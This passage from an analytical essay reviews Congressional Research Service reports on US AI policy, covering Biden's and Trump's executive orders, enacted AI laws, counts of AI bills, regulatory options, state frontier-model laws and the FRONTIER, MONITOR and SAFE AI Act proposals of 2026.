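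CRS covered the order in a separate report, R47843, Harris's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2023), which was out by 17 November. In the April 2024 version, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 actions for over 50 federal entities and listed them in tables with the responsible agency, the due date and the section of the order. There are 27 requirements for safety and security alone. A committee could use these tables in a hearing to ask an agency whether it had met its deadline, which would have been hard with the short 2021 summaries of Trump's orders.

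The tables were useful only briefly, because Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The White House (2025) confirmed the revocation in a letter to the Speaker of the House that March. Harris's February 2025 guide to CRS's AI work still listed R47843, under a heading that marked the order as rescinded, but the guide no longer listed it by November 2026.

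Revoking the order did not automatically undo what agencies had done under it. Trump addressed those actions on 23 January 2025 in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The new order gave officials 180 days to write a plan for strengthening American dominance in AI, as the Economic Policy Institute explained in *EO Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It also told them to review agencies' earlier actions. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy, or propose to do so. The American Immigration Lawyers Association, in its *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), could not tell whether this would end certain visa policies for skilled foreigners.

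### The return to voluntary review

Trump signed another AI order in December 2025, Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is mainly about state AI laws. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, published there as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), returned to the government's access to new models. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of systems' cyber capabilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order states that nothing in its section on this access authorizes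 mandatory licensing or preclearance. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the administration had briefly considered licensing the most powerful models, and concludes that it was still reluctant to regulate the industry.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) explained the order five weeks later in a short brief, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (IF13268, 2026). CRS wrote that voluntary review could fail if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. CRS also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggested that Congress consider how this might affect companies' compliance. A company may reasonably doubt that review is voluntary if the government can also make it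 withdraw a model.

The brief describes an apparent shift from AI safety under Biden to AI security under Trump, giving "encoding alignment with human values" as its example of safety. This exaggerates the contrast, because cyberattacks and weapons were prominent in Biden's reporting rules. The clearer differences are that Biden required companies to report test results on biological weapons and self-replication as well as software vulnerabilities, while the tests in the 2026 order are voluntary and cover only cyber capabilities. CRS left it to Congress to consider whether to keep testing voluntary or require it for certain models before release.

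## Laws, bills and the options put to Congress

### The laws Congress had passed

Mentions of AI in the *Congressional Record* never exceeded nine a year from 2011 to 2016 but reached 129 in 2020, according to a count Harris cited. Her 2021 report describes four laws from the 116th Congress that deal wholly or partly with AI. The broadest is the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defense authorization act.

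The act confirmed Trump's American AI Initiative and set up an office and an interagency committee to coordinate federal research. It also created an advisory committee with members from universities, companies, nonprofits and federal laboratories, and required the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, to support a network of AI research institutes. Congress authorized spending on AI at three agencies through fiscal year 2025, but an authorization provides no money. Congress decides the actual amounts each year, and they may differ from what it authorized.

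Readers can follow three of the act's mandates through Harris's later work. One was for NIST to develop a framework for managing the risks of AI. The framework was still to come in 2021, when Harris suggested that Congress might monitor NIST's progress, and NIST published it in January 2023. It is voluntary, but many companies know it. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan in 2025, many respondents supported the framework, according to the Congressional Research Service report on regulation, R48555.

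Congress also wanted a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers and students the computing power and data that only large companies could afford. The task force delivered its final report in January 2023, and a year later NSF launched a two-year pilot. The resource still had no permanent basis in law, but a bill to provide one was before the House when Harris wrote R48555 in June 2025.

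The third mandate was for a National Academies study of how AI would affect American workers. In 2021 Harris expected the study to appear more than two years after the act became law, and suggested that Congress hold hearings on workforce data in the meantime. Harris reported in August 2023 that the study was still in progress, and the National Academies released it in November 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, almost four years after Congress had asked for it. Neither overview could draw on it, which partly explains why Harris said so little about jobs in 2023.

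The other laws are narrower. The AI in Government Act of 2020 created a center at the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to help agencies adopt AI. It also required the government's personnel office to set up or update a job category for AI work and estimate how many such jobs each agency had and would need. The IOGAN Act, the law on GAN research, directed NSF and NIST to support work on detecting manipulated content, but it doesn't restrict making deepfakes. A fourth law, which Harris left out in 2023, set up a program of loans and guarantees for American exporters competing with China in AI and other fields.

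Two more laws followed in 2022. The CHIPS and Science Act directed NSF, NIST and the Department of Energy to support AI research and technical standards. The Advancing American AI Act covers the government's own use of AI. It comes closest to regulating companies because it required OMB to find a way for federal AI contracts to protect privacy, civil rights and government data, though those terms bind only companies that sell to the government.

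Even rules for the government's own use have been hard to enforce. By January 2025 agencies had listed more than 1,990 current and planned uses of AI in the inventories the same act requires. But in December 2023 the Government Accountability Office made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies that were not fully meeting federal AI requirements, and 31 were still open in May 2025.

All of these laws fund AI, coordinate federal work on it or govern how agencies use it. Harris noted in 2023 that none broadly regulates private AI. In R48555, she counted fewer than 30 enacted laws among the hundreds of bills that had used the term "artificial intelligence" since 2017. Nearly half of those laws were provisions in spending or defense acts.

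### Counting the bills

In the 2023 report, Harris counted AI bills by searching Congress.gov, the official database of legislation, and excluding those that mentioned AI only in passing.

| | 117th Congress (2021–2022) | 118th Congress, to 23 June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | 235 | 94 |
| Bills mainly about AI | 34 | 22 |
| Other bills with AI provisions | 41 | 18 |
| Relevant bills in total | 75 | 40 |
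| Identical or nearly identical bills among these | 25 | 18 |
| Enacted | 6 | 0 |

Harris counts the six laws among the 235 search results in the body of the report, and among the 75 relevant bills in the summary. Both statements can be true if none of the other 160 bills passed. The six are 2.6% of the search results and 8% of the relevant bills. The 8% is more informative, since the other 160 bills had little to do with AI. Harris does not list the six, but elsewhere in the report she names four laws from that Congress that include AI provisions: the two from 2022 described above, an act on training federal buyers of AI, and an act against human trafficking. Her remark that every defense authorization since fiscal year 2019 has covered AI implies a fifth.

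Even 8% looks too low, because it counts duplicate bills separately. Members often introduce the same bill in both chambers, and only one version can become law. Harris's wording leaves it unclear whether the 25 duplicates are all extra copies or include the originals. There were 50 distinct proposals in the first case and at most 62 in the second, so Congress enacted between about 10% and 12% of them.

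The zero for the 118th Congress means very little. Harris ran her search less than six months into a two-year term, and Congress tends to pass AI measures late. Biden signed all four laws she names from the previous Congress in its last five months, between August and December 2022. The two columns are also hard to compare because she gave her search terms only for the second.

In her brief of 9 June 2023, two weeks before the search that produced 40, Harris reported "at least 50" AI-related bills in the 118th Congress. She did not explain the difference in either document. She may have used a looser standard in June, since 50 is between the 40 bills she considered relevant and the 94 in her search results.

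Some of the 40 bills would have restricted AI, for instance in decisions to use nuclear weapons or in workplace surveillance. Others would have required disclosure of AI in political advertisements, and others would have promoted the use of AI in fields such as wildfire detection and weather modeling.

### Oversight or more legislation

In 2021 Harris first asked whether Congress needed to do anything more for the moment. Members had just passed a large AI law. They could spend the next few years checking how agencies carried it out and use what they learned to write better bills, or they could decide that AI was developing too fast, and in too many industries, to wait. Harris did not say how a member might choose. In hindsight, waiting had a weakness, because the workforce study that Congress had ordered took almost four years to arrive.

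Harris then set out options on four subjects. On jobs, she emphasized the lack of evidence, citing a journalist's compilation of 19 studies whose forecasts of jobs lost to automation ranged from 1.8 million to 1 billion. A Gallup study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that researchers lacked the data to understand how new technology affects work. Congress could direct agencies to collect that data. To bring AI experts into government, Congress could expand scholarship programs that require federal service, an option Harris had listed in 2017. One such program in cybersecurity had placed 94% of its 2016 graduates. But students had trouble finding these programs, and agencies would still compete with companies that paid some new PhDs more than $300,000.

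The research options were mostly about money and competition with China. In 2020 a White House advisory council proposed raising nondefense spending on AI research from $1 billion to $10 billion over ten years, or about 26% growth a year. A Senate bill, the Endless Frontier Act, would have authorized $100 billion over five years for a new technology directorate at NSF, which had a total budget of about $8.5 billion a year. Harris cast doubt on such figures by pointing out that Congress had tried to double spending on the physical sciences and engineering through laws in 2007 and 2010, but appropriations never reached the authorized levels. Some opponents preferred research tax credits or lighter regulation, and others worried about the national debt. The CHIPS and Science Act later included the directorate.

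Competition with China was also the main reason for interest in technical standards. In the United States, companies mostly write these by consensus, with NIST taking part, whereas Chinese state agencies write their own and promote them abroad. Harris reported fears that American firms could lose markets if China led the international standards bodies, and that the resulting standards would give less weight to privacy and civil liberties. NIST made modest proposals, including a federal coordinator, career paths for officials who work on standards, and research on how to measure whether a system is trustworthy.

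Only the options on bias came close to regulating companies. Congress could require developers to have their algorithms audited, or to disclose them, in fields such as criminal justice and health care. It could also give people some recourse against decisions that involved AI. Harris cautioned that publishing all of a model's parameters may reveal little about how it works, while disclosing other details could help people game the system or discourage developers who want to license their software. She described a compromise in which outside auditors examine the software in confidence and publish only their results.

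This would suit a proprietary tool such as COMPAS, but the dispute over that tool showed that an auditor would need to know which measure of fairness to apply. Congress would have to choose the measure or leave the choice to an agency, and Harris did not include that decision among her options.

### Broad rules or rules for each sector

By 2023 the main question was whether and how to regulate AI. Harris used two proposals to illustrate broad regulation. The European Union's draft AI Act would sort uses of AI by risk, ban those with "unacceptable risk" and leave those with little or no risk unregulated. The European Parliament had recently voted to add a ban on AI in biometric surveillance and a requirement that generative systems disclose that their output is AI-generated. The milder American proposal, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, would have had the Federal Trade Commission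 require certain organizations to assess the impact of automated systems they used in critical decisions, whether or not those systems were AI.

The alternative was sector-specific regulation, which OMB's 2020 memorandum had already asked agencies to consider. Harris described both approaches but gave few arguments for either. The Congressional Research Service's 2025 report gives more. Supporters of broad rules say they would reduce legal uncertainty for developers and increase public trust in AI. In December 2024, the bipartisan House task force on AI favored a sectoral approach and wanted Congress to check whether a problem was new before legislating, to avoid duplicating existing law.

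The sectoral approach works best where an experienced regulator already exists. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, knows far more about testing a diagnostic tool than a new AI agency would. The approach works less well for general-purpose models, which Harris discussed in the same report. If a model can help someone write a legal brief, diagnose an illness or design a weapon, no single sector's regulator is responsible for the model itself. The EU's final act, adopted in 2024, sets separate duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

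Companies were also asking for regulation in 2023. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, warned that failure to regulate AI would "harm the economy". Harris reported that some analysts thought technology firms wanted rules that protected their own interests, and that others thought the firms still put speed ahead of safety. She did not explain how regulation could benefit a company that has to obey it, but R48555 has an example. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license any AI work above a certain level of capability. Analysts objected that this would make it harder for startups and open-source developers to compete. They may be right about competition, but that doesn't settle whether licensing would make AI safer.

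Harris ended the 2023 report with a page of questions. She asked how Congress could limit harm while supporting innovation, whether the government's existing arrangements were sufficient, and how a proposed new AI agency would fit with them. She also asked how far the government should help academics and startups get access to research resources. The final bullet point combines disclosure, the testing of AI systems and effects on the workforce. The workforce had been the first of her selected issues in the 2021 report.

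The two-page brief of June 2023 is more specific on some of these points than the final page of the longer report. In it, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider requiring independent tests of large proprietary models and restricting generative AI in high-risk settings.

### The 2025 report on regulation

R48555 covers state laws, which the 2023 report does not discuss. In the first four months of 2025, legislators in at least 48 states introduced more than 1,000 bills that mentioned AI. California had already passed laws requiring developers to mark AI-generated content and to disclose what data they used for training. Its governor vetoed a third bill, which would have required safety tests for certain large models. Companies complain about the cost of complying with different state laws, which falls hardest on small firms. This is an argument for one national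 law, but not for any particular level of strictness.

The Congressional Research Service report also gives the case against new regulation. Opponents say that existing laws already apply to AI, that the technology is changing too fast for good rules, and that the costs of regulation could help China catch up. Some evidence supports the first point. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission accused the drugstore chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition unfairly on its customers, and the company agreed not to use the technology for five years. But the commission acted after customers had been affected, which would be a poor way to deal with a risk of irreversible harm. Other analysts say Congress does not have to choose between regulation and innovation, and favor a mix of targeted measures.

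Harris suggested that Congress could aim mainly at safety, security or faster innovation, or combine them. Her more practical distinction is between regulating the technology itself, its use across all sectors, and its use within one sector. A threshold based on computing power, for example, regulates the technology itself and makes clear who is covered, but it can go out of date quickly.

Some of the options in R48555 are close to instructions. Congress could ask the Government Accountability Office to find out what powers agencies have over AI, information that most agencies never published in response to OMB's memorandum. It could also give the government's AI Safety Institute a legal basis, or set up "regulatory sandboxes", where companies test products under supervision while exempt from certain rules.

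### Bills since 2025

Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. It makes publishing intimate images of people without their consent a federal crime, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them on request. Sixteen days later, R48555 stated that no federal law had established prohibitions on AI use. The act is a narrow exception to that statement, unless Harris meant only broad prohibitions. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed the act that December as the only AI bill enacted. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reported that Congress passed another defense authorization act the same month, with provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI.

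States moved faster than Congress, and by October 2026 California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on the most advanced models, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. On 23 July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the draft's provisions on advanced models separately as the FRONTIER Act (*Congress moves at tech pace*). Their bill would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced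 in House*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and there are now two stronger proposals. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three proposals on 4 December. None had become law.

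| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Federal control | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Approval required before release | Binding safety standards and power to block release |

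Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, so all three sponsors favor a new agency, which Harris had asked about in 2023. Unlike the Great American AI Act, none would override stronger state laws. Two rely on outside testing, similar to the third-party audits in the 2021 report, though Harris was considering audits for bias.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government's AI testing center require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people in charge of AI research. Neither overview includes such a provision among its options, although Harris mentioned in 2021 that there were calls to slow AI development. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three, but say its biggest problem is its timetable, because most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

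The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse unless its sponsors reintroduce it.
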